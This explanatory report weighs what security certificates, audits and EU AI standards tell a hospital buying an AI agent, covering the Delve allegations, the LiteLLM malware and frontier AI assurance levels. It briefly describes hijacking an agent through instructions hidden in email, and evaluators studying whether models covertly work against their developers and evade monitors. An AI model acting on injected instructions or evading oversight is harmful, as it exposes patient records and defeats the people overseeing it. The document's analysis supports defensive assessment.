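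A Common Criteria certificate covers a product, not the company that makes it. *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) is an interview with Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University, whose laboratory builds tools for analysing these certificates. The vendor writes a document called the Security Target, which sets out its security claims for a defined product in a defined configuration. An accredited laboratory then evaluates the product against those claims. As Bakhtina explains, "meets the criteria" means that the product meets the criteria the vendor claimed. Vendors often base the Security Target on a Protection Profile, a shared template for one type of product, such as smartcards. This makes it harder for them to claim only what is easy to achieve.

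Of the established schemes, Common Criteria comes closest to providing the kind of security claim the hospital wants. Evaluators try to break the product, and they grade the attacker they are imitating by the time, expertise, product knowledge, access and equipment available to the attacker. However, the method works only if the product stays the same and the claim is precise enough to evaluate. It therefore suits a smartcard chip far better than an AI agent whose supplier may replace the model, rewrite the agent's standing instructions or connect it to a new database within a year.

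FIPS 140, an American scheme that Bakhtina also discusses, is narrower. It covers only a cryptographic module, the hardware or software that encrypts data, and not the application around it. A supplier could truthfully advertise a validated module even if its agent decrypted patient records and emailed them to a stranger.

HITRUST's AI Security Assessment and Certification is for deployed AI systems, and its stated objective is to "prove AI systems are secure". Authorised assessors test all the applicable controls, whereas HITRUST says ISO/IEC 42001 audits test them selectively. HITRUST then reviews the results centrally to limit differences between assessors' standards.

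That is an advantage over a management certificate. Such an assessment should catch a company that had switched off the filter screening its agent's email, as in the example at the start. But HITRUST does not mention anyone attacking the system as part of the assessment. An assessor can confirm that the filter is on without learning how often a well-written malicious email gets past it. The evidence supports the claim that the protections exist and operate, which is weaker than what HITRUST claims.

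BSI announced three AI schemes on 14 October 2026. One of them, the AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models, covers the finished application, including the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails, which is what the hospital would want assessed. Biometric Update lists the measures as answer correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and summary quality, but does not mention resistance to attack. The hospital's agent could therefore score well on all five and still follow an instruction hidden in a referral.

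BSI's AI Risk Management Assessment looks at how well a developer identifies and controls the risks of a particular product. It uses a framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894. A developer that passes receives a certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust. BSI's remaining scheme is for high-risk biometric systems under EU law.

| Document | What the assessor examines | Does anyone attack the system? | How long it lasts | What the hospital can conclude |
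|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | How the company manages information security, within a scope it chose | The auditor does not | Three years, with yearly surveillance | The company had an orderly way of managing security. This is not direct evidence about the agent |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the company manages its AI | The auditor does not | Three years, with yearly surveillance | Somebody is responsible for AI risks and records decisions about them |
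| SOC 2, Type 1 | The design of the company's controls on one day | The accountant does not | No expiry date, but it describes a single day | The controls looked suitable that day |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | The design and operation of the controls over a period | The accountant does not, though a control may require the company to hire testers | No expiry date; buyers usually want one less than a year old | The controls worked in the accountant's tests, apart from the failures listed |
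| Common Criteria certificate | One version of a product in one configuration | Yes, up to a stated strength of attacker | Usually five years | That version met the vendor's claims in that configuration at the time |
| HITRUST AI security certification | Security controls in a deployed AI system | HITRUST describes tests of controls, not attacks | One or two years, depending on the assessment it accompanies | The protections exist and operate |
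| BSI performance assessment | The quality of a finished application's answers | No attacks reported | No period reported | The application performs well. This is no evidence of resistance to attack |
| BSI risk management assessment | How the developer handles one product's risks | No attacks reported | No period reported | The developer has considered the risks of this product and manages them |

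The documents are more useful in combination. A SOC 2 Type 2 report could give the hospital reasonable confidence that former employees can't log in and that somebody reviews the access logs. Records often leak when these controls fail, and a prompt-injection test doesn't check them. But even together, ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports don't show whether instructions in a stranger's email could manipulate the AI.

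### When the product changes

Bakhtina describes how a procurement manager might spend the first hour with a Common Criteria document, looking for the exact product and version, the assurance level, the configuration the laboratory evaluated, and whatever the vendor declared out of scope. This could take more than an hour, since the documents often run to around 100 pages. After that, the document is no longer useful, because it describes the product at one moment in the past and can't show whether the certificate is still active.

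In her team's 2024 analysis, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities matched to certified products other than smartcards were disclosed after the certification date. A buyer who relies only on the certificate therefore misses more than half of the known vulnerabilities in that sample, and also needs the vendor's later security notices. The finding doesn't prove that the laboratories did poor work, because researchers keep finding flaws in any product that people use, and some of these may lie outside the Security Target.

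An agent makes the problem worse because its supplier can change it overnight. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would remain valid after such a change because it doesn't cover the agent's behaviour. The hospital could require in the contract that the supplier announce any change of model and repeat the relevant tests.

ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and related technologies, published a specification in January 2026 for conformity assessment based on continuous auditing. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* explains that ETSI intended it particularly for AI systems that change over time. Continuous checks should shorten the time between a change and its discovery, but they can detect only what somebody has chosen to measure. Continuously recording answer quality, for example, would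 not show whether a system is vulnerable to prompt injection, just as BSI's one-off test did not.

### The requirement in EU law

The schemes described so far are mostly voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes cybersecurity a legal requirement for some systems. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Somebody who hijacks an agent by email fits that description well, but it is less clear whether it covers a doctor with a valid login who jailbreaks the agent.

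Article 15 states the property and roughly describes the attacker but, unlike the security claim about release 4.2, gives no budget or period. A law covering everything from recruitment software to medical devices could hardly specify a number of attempts. Two suppliers could therefore both claim to meet Article 15 after tests of very different severity, unless a standard supplies the detail.

The hospital's agent may not count as high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues describe two ways a system can qualify. The first applies to AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, but only if the law governing that product requires an outside assessment. The second covers a list of sensitive uses, including biometrics, employment, education and critical infrastructure. A system on the list can still be excluded if it poses no significant risk of harm, for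 example because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

An agent that drafts letters and follows up on test results would probably fall outside both routes. If the supplier marketed it as a tool for deciding which patients to refer, it might count as a medical device and fall under the first. An attacker who hijacked either version would reach the same records, but the category depends mainly on the system's purpose and much less on what an attacker could do with it. Jacobs and colleagues make a related criticism of the Act. They argue that it does not adequately account for risks specific to AI because it relies on existing product laws. Even if the agent fell outside both routes, data protection law would require the hospital and its supplier to secure the records.

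High-risk systems do not always need an outside assessor either. For listed uses other than biometrics, such as employment and education, providers assess their own systems. Providers of biometric systems may do the same if they fully apply harmonised standards or the EU's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, which is an assessor designated by a national authority. Medical devices follow the procedures in their own regulations, with the AI requirements added. So for many high-risk systems, the official declaration of conformity will be another statement by the developer, though regulators can punish the developer if it is false.

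An accredited assessor must still be designated under the AI Act before it becomes a notified body. DEKRA, a testing company, announced in March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess high-risk biometric systems, but Biometric Update found no announcement that it had been designated. BSI cannot yet issue the formal certificate and is running its biometric scheme as a pilot to help providers prepare.

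None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

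Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt from them until their design changes significantly. The hospital could therefore buy a high-risk system in 2027 that never has to meet Article 15. A supplier that advertises its product today as certified under the Act's high-risk rules can at most have prepared for them.

### The draft standard behind Article 15

CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible for most European standards, are writing a standard to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. Once the European Commission has accepted such a standard and published its reference, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Their draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is numbered prEN 18282 and dates from May 2026. Its cover carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard.

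The draft covers poisoned training data, tampered models, deceptive inputs, theft of confidential information and flaws in the model itself, and has a separate clause on threats to generative AI. It also defines indirect prompt injection, the email attack that concerns the hospital. A chapter on testing has clauses on adversarial tests, red-teaming, assumptions about what the attacker knows, acceptance criteria and when in a system's life tests are required. If the final version keeps those clauses demanding, providers will have to produce kinds of evidence that the ISO certificates don't require.

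Under the draft, providers can use an alternative where a technique is not reasonably attainable and justify it in their technical documentation. CEN and CENELEC state that the measures cannot guarantee security against every attack. They also leave conventional cybersecurity to other standards. A break-in using a stolen password would therefore be outside the draft's scope, and the hospital would still need the sort of evidence found in a SOC 2 report.

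Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 July 2026, according to the entry for DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition. The next step may be quick because CEN and CENELEC (2025), to speed up their AI standards, decided that they can skip the formal vote if this consultation stage ends in approval, and hold any comments for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. If they use it here, they could publish the standard with a serious gap that a reviewer had found in the testing chapter, and correct it later.

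### Voluntary requirements from ETSI and NIST

ETSI has already finished a standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, which sets out 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains that it grew out of British and American guidance, including a UK government code of practice. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

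EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is an official European standard, but following it is not a legal duty. The Estonian standards body's entry for it lists no related directive or regulation. Companies can choose whether to follow it, and they can also commit to it in a contract.

The wording of that promise would matter, because ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers must test the security of everything they release. They must also give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, which could limit the damage from a successful attack on the hospital's agent. But ETSI only recommends that they use independent security testers and treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh tests. A supplier could therefore meet every requirement with tests run by its own staff, and not repeat them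 after changing the model.

ETSI also places duties on the organisation that deploys the system, which it calls the system operator and which could well be the hospital. System operators must test a system before deploying it, with support from the developer. A hospital where nobody has ever tested a language model would have to hire somebody or rely heavily on the supplier, whose work it was trying to check. It would do better to make ETSI's recommendations contractual obligations and require the supplier to pay for independent testers whom the hospital chooses.

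The American equivalent is less advanced. NIST publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and other organisations may adopt. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to write overlays, which adapt the catalogue to AI systems. The project's name included "Securing AI Systems" until 20 October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

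NIST has proposed five overlays, covering assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. By that date the project page listed no finished overlays, only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay from January 2026. NIST (2026) presents the outline as a discussion draft for inclusion in later reports. For a single agent like the hospital's, NIST has described the intended use but has not yet listed an overlay that the hospital could ask its supplier to follow.

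## When a certificate says little about security

A certificate should make the hospital more confident in a supplier only if suppliers with good security are more likely to hold one than suppliers with weak security. That depends on both how strict the assessors are and which companies apply.

### Who applies and who passes

Suppose 1,000 companies sell AI agents to hospitals, and 300 of them have weak security. All 1,000 apply for a certificate, and assessors pass 95% of the sound companies and 60% of the weak ones. Then 665 sound companies and 180 weak ones hold certificates, so 21% of certified companies are weak. A hospital would have guessed 30% before seeing a certificate, so it learns only a little from one. It would learn more from a missing certificate, since 120 of the 155 companies that failed, or 77%, are weak.

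In practice, companies choose whether to apply. A sound, well-known company may win customers without a certificate, while a weak one may have little else to show them. If 90% of the weak companies apply but only 40% of the sound ones do, equally strict assessors will certify 162 weak companies and 266 sound ones. Then 38% of certified companies are weak, compared with 24% of uncertified ones. A hospital that insisted on a certificate would be more likely to choose a weak supplier than one that picked from all the companies at random.

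Bayes' rule gives the chance that a company is weak, given that it holds a certificate:

P(weak | certified) = P(certified | weak) × P(weak) / P(certified)

When companies choose whether to apply, a weak company's chance of getting a certificate is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. Weak companies make up 30% of all companies, and 42.8% of all companies hold a certificate, so the share of certified companies that are weak is 0.54 × 0.3 / 0.428, or 38%. A certificate counts in a company's favour only if a sound company is more likely to get one than a weak company is. Here a sound company's chance is 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%, well below the weak company's 54%.

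The table shows that stricter assessors can make up for a bad mix of applicants. All its figures assume that assessors pass 95% of sound applicants.

| Who applies | Weak applicants that pass | Weak companies among the certified | Weak companies among the uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company | 60% | 21% | 77% |
| Every company | 10% | 4% | 89% |
| 90% of weak companies, 40% of sound ones | 60% | 38% | 24% |
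| 90% of weak companies, 40% of sound ones | 10% | 9% | 39% |

With the worse mix of applicants, the certificate becomes a good sign only if assessors pass fewer than about 42% of the weak ones. Buyers will struggle to find out that pass rate, because even the assessors can't tell which weak companies they passed by mistake.

### A study of online trust seals

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found this effect in a real market. Two American organisations, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, sold seals that websites displayed beside their sign-up forms and checkouts. To find out which sites deserved a seal, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual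 computers and scanned for spyware.

Edelman compared these ratings with the seal providers' member lists across about half a million popular sites. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained when he controlled for a site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. Sites with seals also tend to be more complex, which gives them more ways to fail an automated test, so he repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The association was weaker but still statistically significant.

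The BBBOnLine seal did better. Only three of its 287 sites, or 1%, were untrustworthy, but with so few failures the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. Edelman writes that the advantage held among complex sites too, although his table shows a negative coefficient for them. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites declared about themselves. The extra work led to a backlog. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

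TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, because it earned a fee when it certified a site and nothing when it refused. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, which is roughly the opposite of the guarantee Akerlof suggested as a remedy for markets where buyers cannot judge quality.

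Edelman also checked old TRUSTe member lists against SiteAdvisor's later ratings. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were rated untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. This assumes that sites didn't change their behaviour. He suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good name, and that worse sites could then profit from it because users were slow to notice the decline.

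TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err toward calling sites untrustworthy. But if SiteAdvisor was too harsh on all sites, that would raise both percentages and would not explain why TRUSTe's was twice as high. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed, and TRUSTe never promised to certify only sites that sent little email.

ISO 27001 and SOC 2 auditors check records, so these schemes shouldn't be as lenient as one based on self-assessment. Adverse selection is also likely to be milder for SOC 2, because large customers expect nearly every technology supplier to have a report, so secure suppliers get one too. It could be stronger for newer AI certificates. If they follow TRUSTe's pattern, early holders will be better than average and later ones worse.

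### Whether certified products and companies are safer

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) is the Masaryk University study that found about six in ten vulnerabilities became known after certification. The researchers collected the records of 5,356 active and archived Common Criteria certificates and wrote software to match the products with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. In a manual check of 100 certificates, 89% of the product matches were correct. The software found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates.

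About 41% of the matched vulnerabilities were already public when the product received its certificate. The laboratories may not have missed them, since a vendor may have fixed the flaw or left the affected feature out of the evaluation. In at least one case, though, three vulnerabilities were public before certification and the vendor didn't fix them until three years after it.

Janovsky and colleagues left smartcards out of this analysis because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. The few smartcard flaws they found included ROCA, which let attackers work out private keys generated by certified chips. *SoK* (2026), a paper by a Common Criteria evaluator, cites ROCA and similar cases as evidence that products can conform on paper without being secure in use.

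Neither percentage shows whether certified products are safer than uncertified ones, because the researchers had no comparison group of uncertified products of the same type and age. Among certified products, those with higher assurance levels had less severe vulnerabilities on average (a rank correlation of −0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1), but not significantly fewer of them. This is mildly encouraging, although makers of different types of product tend to aim for different levels, which might explain some of the difference in severity.

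HITRUST's *Addressing the AI Security Chasm* reports that 99.62% of HITRUST-certified environments were free of breaches. It gives no rate for similar organisations without the certificate. If 0.4% of those also had a breach, the certificate would be useless as a predictor, but if 4% did, certified environments would have about a tenth of the risk. A buyer would also need to know the period covered, what counted as a breach and how HITRUST learned of breaches. The figure is for certified environments in general, not AI agents specifically.

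Even with a good comparison group, it would be hard to tell whether certification made companies safer or whether safer companies were more likely to seek it. A regulator deciding whether to make certification compulsory needs to know this, but the hospital doesn't, because it only wants to predict how safe its supplier is.

Recorded breaches are also an unreliable measure in any study of ISO 27001 or SOC 2, because companies with good monitoring discover more of their own breaches. A certified company with sound security could therefore have a worse record than a careless company that never detected its breaches.

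### The allegations against Delve

A certificate carries no information if every applicant passes. In March 2026, an anonymous former customer claimed that Delve, an American startup that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits, was selling roughly this kind of certificate. Delve was backed by the startup investor Y Combinator and valued at $300 million, and it promised to finish in days a job that usually takes months.

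According to *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), Delve's software gave customers finished policies, a standard list of ten risks and minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, all of which they could accept with a few clicks. Delve then allegedly wrote the auditor's tests and conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence, and the auditor signed. DeepDelver estimated that more than 99% of Delve's customers over the previous six months had used one of two audit firms.

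Delve also gave each customer a public page listing the customer's security measures. DeepDelver's company could publish its page before it had done any work. The page listed a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system, but the company had only run an automated scan.

Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026) describes an allegation that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports used almost the same text and differed only in the customer's name, logo and signature.

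Delve denied the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company said that it supplies software and does not issue reports, and that licensed auditors test the controls independently and reach their own conclusions. It described the board minutes as templates for customers to edit, and said that overlap between reports was normal because many companies adopt the same controls.

That last point explains only part of the similarity. Two companies can reasonably use the same wording for a rule about passwords. But a SOC 2 report also describes the company's own system and gives the results of the auditor's tests, and these should vary across hundreds of companies. Still, similar text doesn't prove that nobody did the tests, because an auditor could have done the work and then pasted in standard wording.

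Delve's later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more apologetic. In it, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, wrote that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" while growing quickly. He said that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, had stopped any automation that interacted with audits, and was offering customers free repeat audits. He also called the posts a smear campaign and said they relied on fabricated claims and on data that an attacker had stolen by posing as a customer.

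If someone did steal the data, the theft wouldn't make it false. Kaushik's account implies that the leaked spreadsheet was genuine, since he says the attacker copied it from Delve. The offer of free audits is consistent with the allegations, but a company that had done nothing wrong might make the same offer to calm its customers.

Y Combinator cut ties with Delve in early April, according to Villpress' *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* (2026). Development Corporate reported that Accorp, one of the two audit firms, had publicly denied any affiliation with Delve. No regulator or court appears to have published a finding on the allegations, so they remain unproven.

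DeepDelver's account also describes how little a supplier may care about the quality of its own certificate. The company wanted a certificate quickly so that it could close sales, and it adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. Its customers, who would rely on the certificate, took no part in choosing the auditor.

For those customers, a worthless report does not prove that their security is weak. Scape, a Delve client, makes this argument in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), stating that its controls exist and operate independently of Delve. That may well be true, but it is the company's own claim. In the example with 1,000 companies, a buyer who discards a worthless certificate goes back to assuming a 30% chance that the supplier's security is weak.

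### The malware in LiteLLM

Five days after DeepDelver's post, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests from a company's software to models from many developers. Such programs, called AI gateways, usually hold the passwords and keys for those services, which makes them attractive to thieves. The malware was designed to steal credentials. TierZero reports that the malicious versions were available for about three hours on 24 March 2026. They were discovered partly because a bug in the malware crashed a researcher's computer.

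The next day, LiteLLM's website still advertised the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications it had obtained through Delve, according to TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026). On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it would seek new certification with Vanta, a competitor of Delve. Its chief executive, Dholakia, added in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company was looking for independent auditors to check its compliance. LiteLLM has since completed a new SOC 2 Type 2 report (*Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*).

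Even a proper audit might not have prevented the attack. Auditors look at how a company controls changes to its software, so a careful one might have noticed that too many people or tools could publish a release. However, auditors sample past records and aren't there when someone misuses a stolen password. Also, the malware was in LiteLLM's open-source package, which a report on only the company's paid service would not have covered.

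The attack also doesn't show that Delve's customers were less secure than other companies. A second customer, Context AI, had a security incident that helped hackers break into Vercel, a web-hosting company, according to TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*. But Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers, and at the 0.38% breach rate that HITRUST reports for environments it has certified, a group of that size would have about six breaches. Two known incidents are therefore not evidence of an unusually high rate, although others may have gone unreported.

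### The case for certification

*The Delve Scandal*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, defends SOC 2 as valuable when auditors apply it properly. It says the conduct alleged at Delve is probably not the norm, but concedes that nobody can tell how common it is. The calculations at the start of this section support a qualified version of this defence. If most companies apply for certification, even a lenient assessor reduces the share of weak suppliers from 30% to 21%, and a strict one reduces it to 4%.

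Certification can improve security as well as measure it. A supplier that has to close ten forgotten accounts before the auditor will sign is safer afterwards, whatever the buyer concludes from the report. One audit can also serve hundreds of customers. The hospital probably has dozens of suppliers and could not inspect them all, and the suppliers would not have time to receive an inspector from every hospital.

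Having no outside assessor is usually worse, because the hospital would then have to rely on a questionnaire the supplier fills in itself, which is close to how TRUSTe worked.

### Reading a report before relying on it

The hospital should first check the report's scope. Its description of the system should name the agent, the company whose model the agent uses, and the places where the agent stores patient records. If the description could apply to any software company, the hospital should ask why. If the report excludes a supplier that handles patient data, the hospital should ask for separate evidence about that supplier.

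The hospital should also check which period the report covers. If the supplier has since changed the model or connected the agent to new systems, the hospital needs to know what the supplier tested after those changes. HITRUST points out that a control can keep working as designed and still be inadequate against newer attacks.

Exceptions are the failures that the auditor found. A few minor ones, with an explanation of how the company fixed them, are a reasonably good sign, because they suggest that the auditor checked. One clean report may simply mean that the company is well run, but clean reports for hundreds of companies are suspicious. Delve told DeepDelver's company that none of Delve's customers had ever failed an audit, and the company found this reassuring, although a buyer who considered the pass rate would have taken it as a warning.

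The assessor's independence is the hardest part to judge from the document. Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance* recommends asking who chose the auditor and whether anyone drafted the conclusions before the testing. Boulay is an audit firm with a commercial interest in this advice, but the questions are sensible. The hospital can look up the accountant's licence and contact the accountant's firm directly to confirm that it issued the report. It can also ask how much of that firm's business comes from the software company that recommended it.

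A low price is another clue. DeepDelver's company negotiated Delve's fee for SOC 2 down from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole fee had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. A hospital whose supplier bought such a package should ask for the penetration tester's own report, which should show the dates, the hours worked and whether anyone tried to attack the agent through its inbox.

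## Independent audits of AI developers

The hospital's supplier rents its model from the company that developed it, which the supplier's SOC 2 report may not cover. Someone has to examine the developer to find out whether it protects the model. In an independent audit, outsiders study a developer's claims, systems and practices, including non-public material, then give an opinion and state how confident they are in it.

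Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose such audits in detail in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Their scheme leaves out companies that only build on somebody else's model, such as the hospital's supplier, but they argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if the model's developer has also been audited. Several of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI developers and would probably get more work if the proposal succeeded.

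### How an audit differs from a certificate or a test

Suppose a developer claims that no outsider can steal its model weights. A certificate might show that it has a policy on who may open the files. If a red team spent two weeks trying to break in and failed, that would show that this particular team couldn't do it in that time. An auditor could read the policy and the red team's report, ask who is exempt from the policy, and check the answer against the access logs. The auditor could then judge how well the evidence supports the developer's claim.

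Auditors need more freedom than certificate assessors, who work from a fixed list of criteria. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen an inquiry when something looks wrong.

Auditors can also use evidence that a developer has good reason not to publish. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its weaknesses gives competitors and plaintiffs a guide to them, a risk it could avoid by staying quiet. An auditor can read the confidential version and publish only the conclusions and the reasoning. The hospital then has to trust the auditor, but that may be easier than trusting a company with a product to sell.

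### How a correct finding can mislead

Suppose auditors spend three weeks examining a developer's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the developer's models. They find that customers need strong credentials, that the developer limits how many requests each customer can send, and that staff investigate suspicious use. But the developer keeps the models' weights on a server that any researcher's laptop can reach. A thief who copied them could prepare an attack on the hospital's agent without facing any of the API's protections.

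Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, which means judging a whole company by one part of it or by a simplified picture of it. The auditors were right about the API, but anyone who concluded that the developer was secure would be wrong. At least two frontier developers have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

The choice of model can cause the same error. Suppose a developer runs twelve versions, one of them badly protected, and the auditors examine three. If the auditors choose at random, they have a 75% chance of missing the badly protected one. If the developer chooses, it can leave that version out. An audit of the right version can still go out of date when the developer relaxes a filter. A model that behaves well in a chat window may also do harm once a supplier connects it to email and patient records.

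To avoid such errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study the whole company, including its hardware and how its managers decide what to release. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the conditions they were based on change.

### Four levels of assurance

Few audits could cover a whole company in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. The levels don't grade the developer, so auditors could conclude with high confidence from an AAL-3 audit that a company's security was terrible.

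| Level | Duration | Access to models and staff | What the auditors take on trust | Example of a conclusion | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company tells them | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | $300,000–$600,000 |
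| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of logs, records of past incidents, interviews across several departments | That their samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | The auditors reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, all relevant staff and any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
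| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several separately chosen teams with full access, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Very little, though a completely new way of cheating could still work | The company is keeping to agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Several million dollars a year |

For the hospital, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. At AAL-1, auditors can try their own attacks on a model, but they would probably not discover that staff ignore the written security rules. At AAL-2, they can repeat a sample of the developer's tests and find out whether the developer published only the flattering results. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. A developer determined to deceive the auditors could still succeed at AAL-2.

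Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can. It might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

In January 2026, the authors considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They guessed that these levels might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon. Their cost estimates are also rough, and they call their descriptions of the levels preliminary sketches. They justify the scheme by reasoning and by experience in other industries, so it is still unclear how many more flaws an AAL-2 audit would find than an AAL-1 audit.

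### What published assessments have reached

Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 to be the highest level that audits had reached when they wrote. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level.

METR (2026) later reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that its models could automate research and development. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could not have done this review from public documents alone, but it still depended heavily on what Anthropic told it, which is typical of AAL-1.

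Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The assessment went beyond testing one public product, but it covered only four weeks, so it still seems closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2.

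Both assessments concern dangers from the models themselves, such as agents pursuing goals their developers did not intend. They are valuable for that purpose, but they don't measure how easily a stranger could hijack the hospital's agent by email.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Longer assessments with more access may follow. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

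Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. OpenAI has described its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those controls could include defences against intruders, but a company could also meet the commitment without having those defences assessed.

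Anthropic began with METR, six of whose employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR may report on risks, incidents and company practices, which could include security failures.

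Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, is to cover subjects including adversarial testing.

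OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro describes the four assignments. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

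An agent that evades its monitors could leak patient records without any outside attacker, so this work is relevant to security. As ITPro describes them, none of the four assignments is about prompt injection or the theft of model weights.

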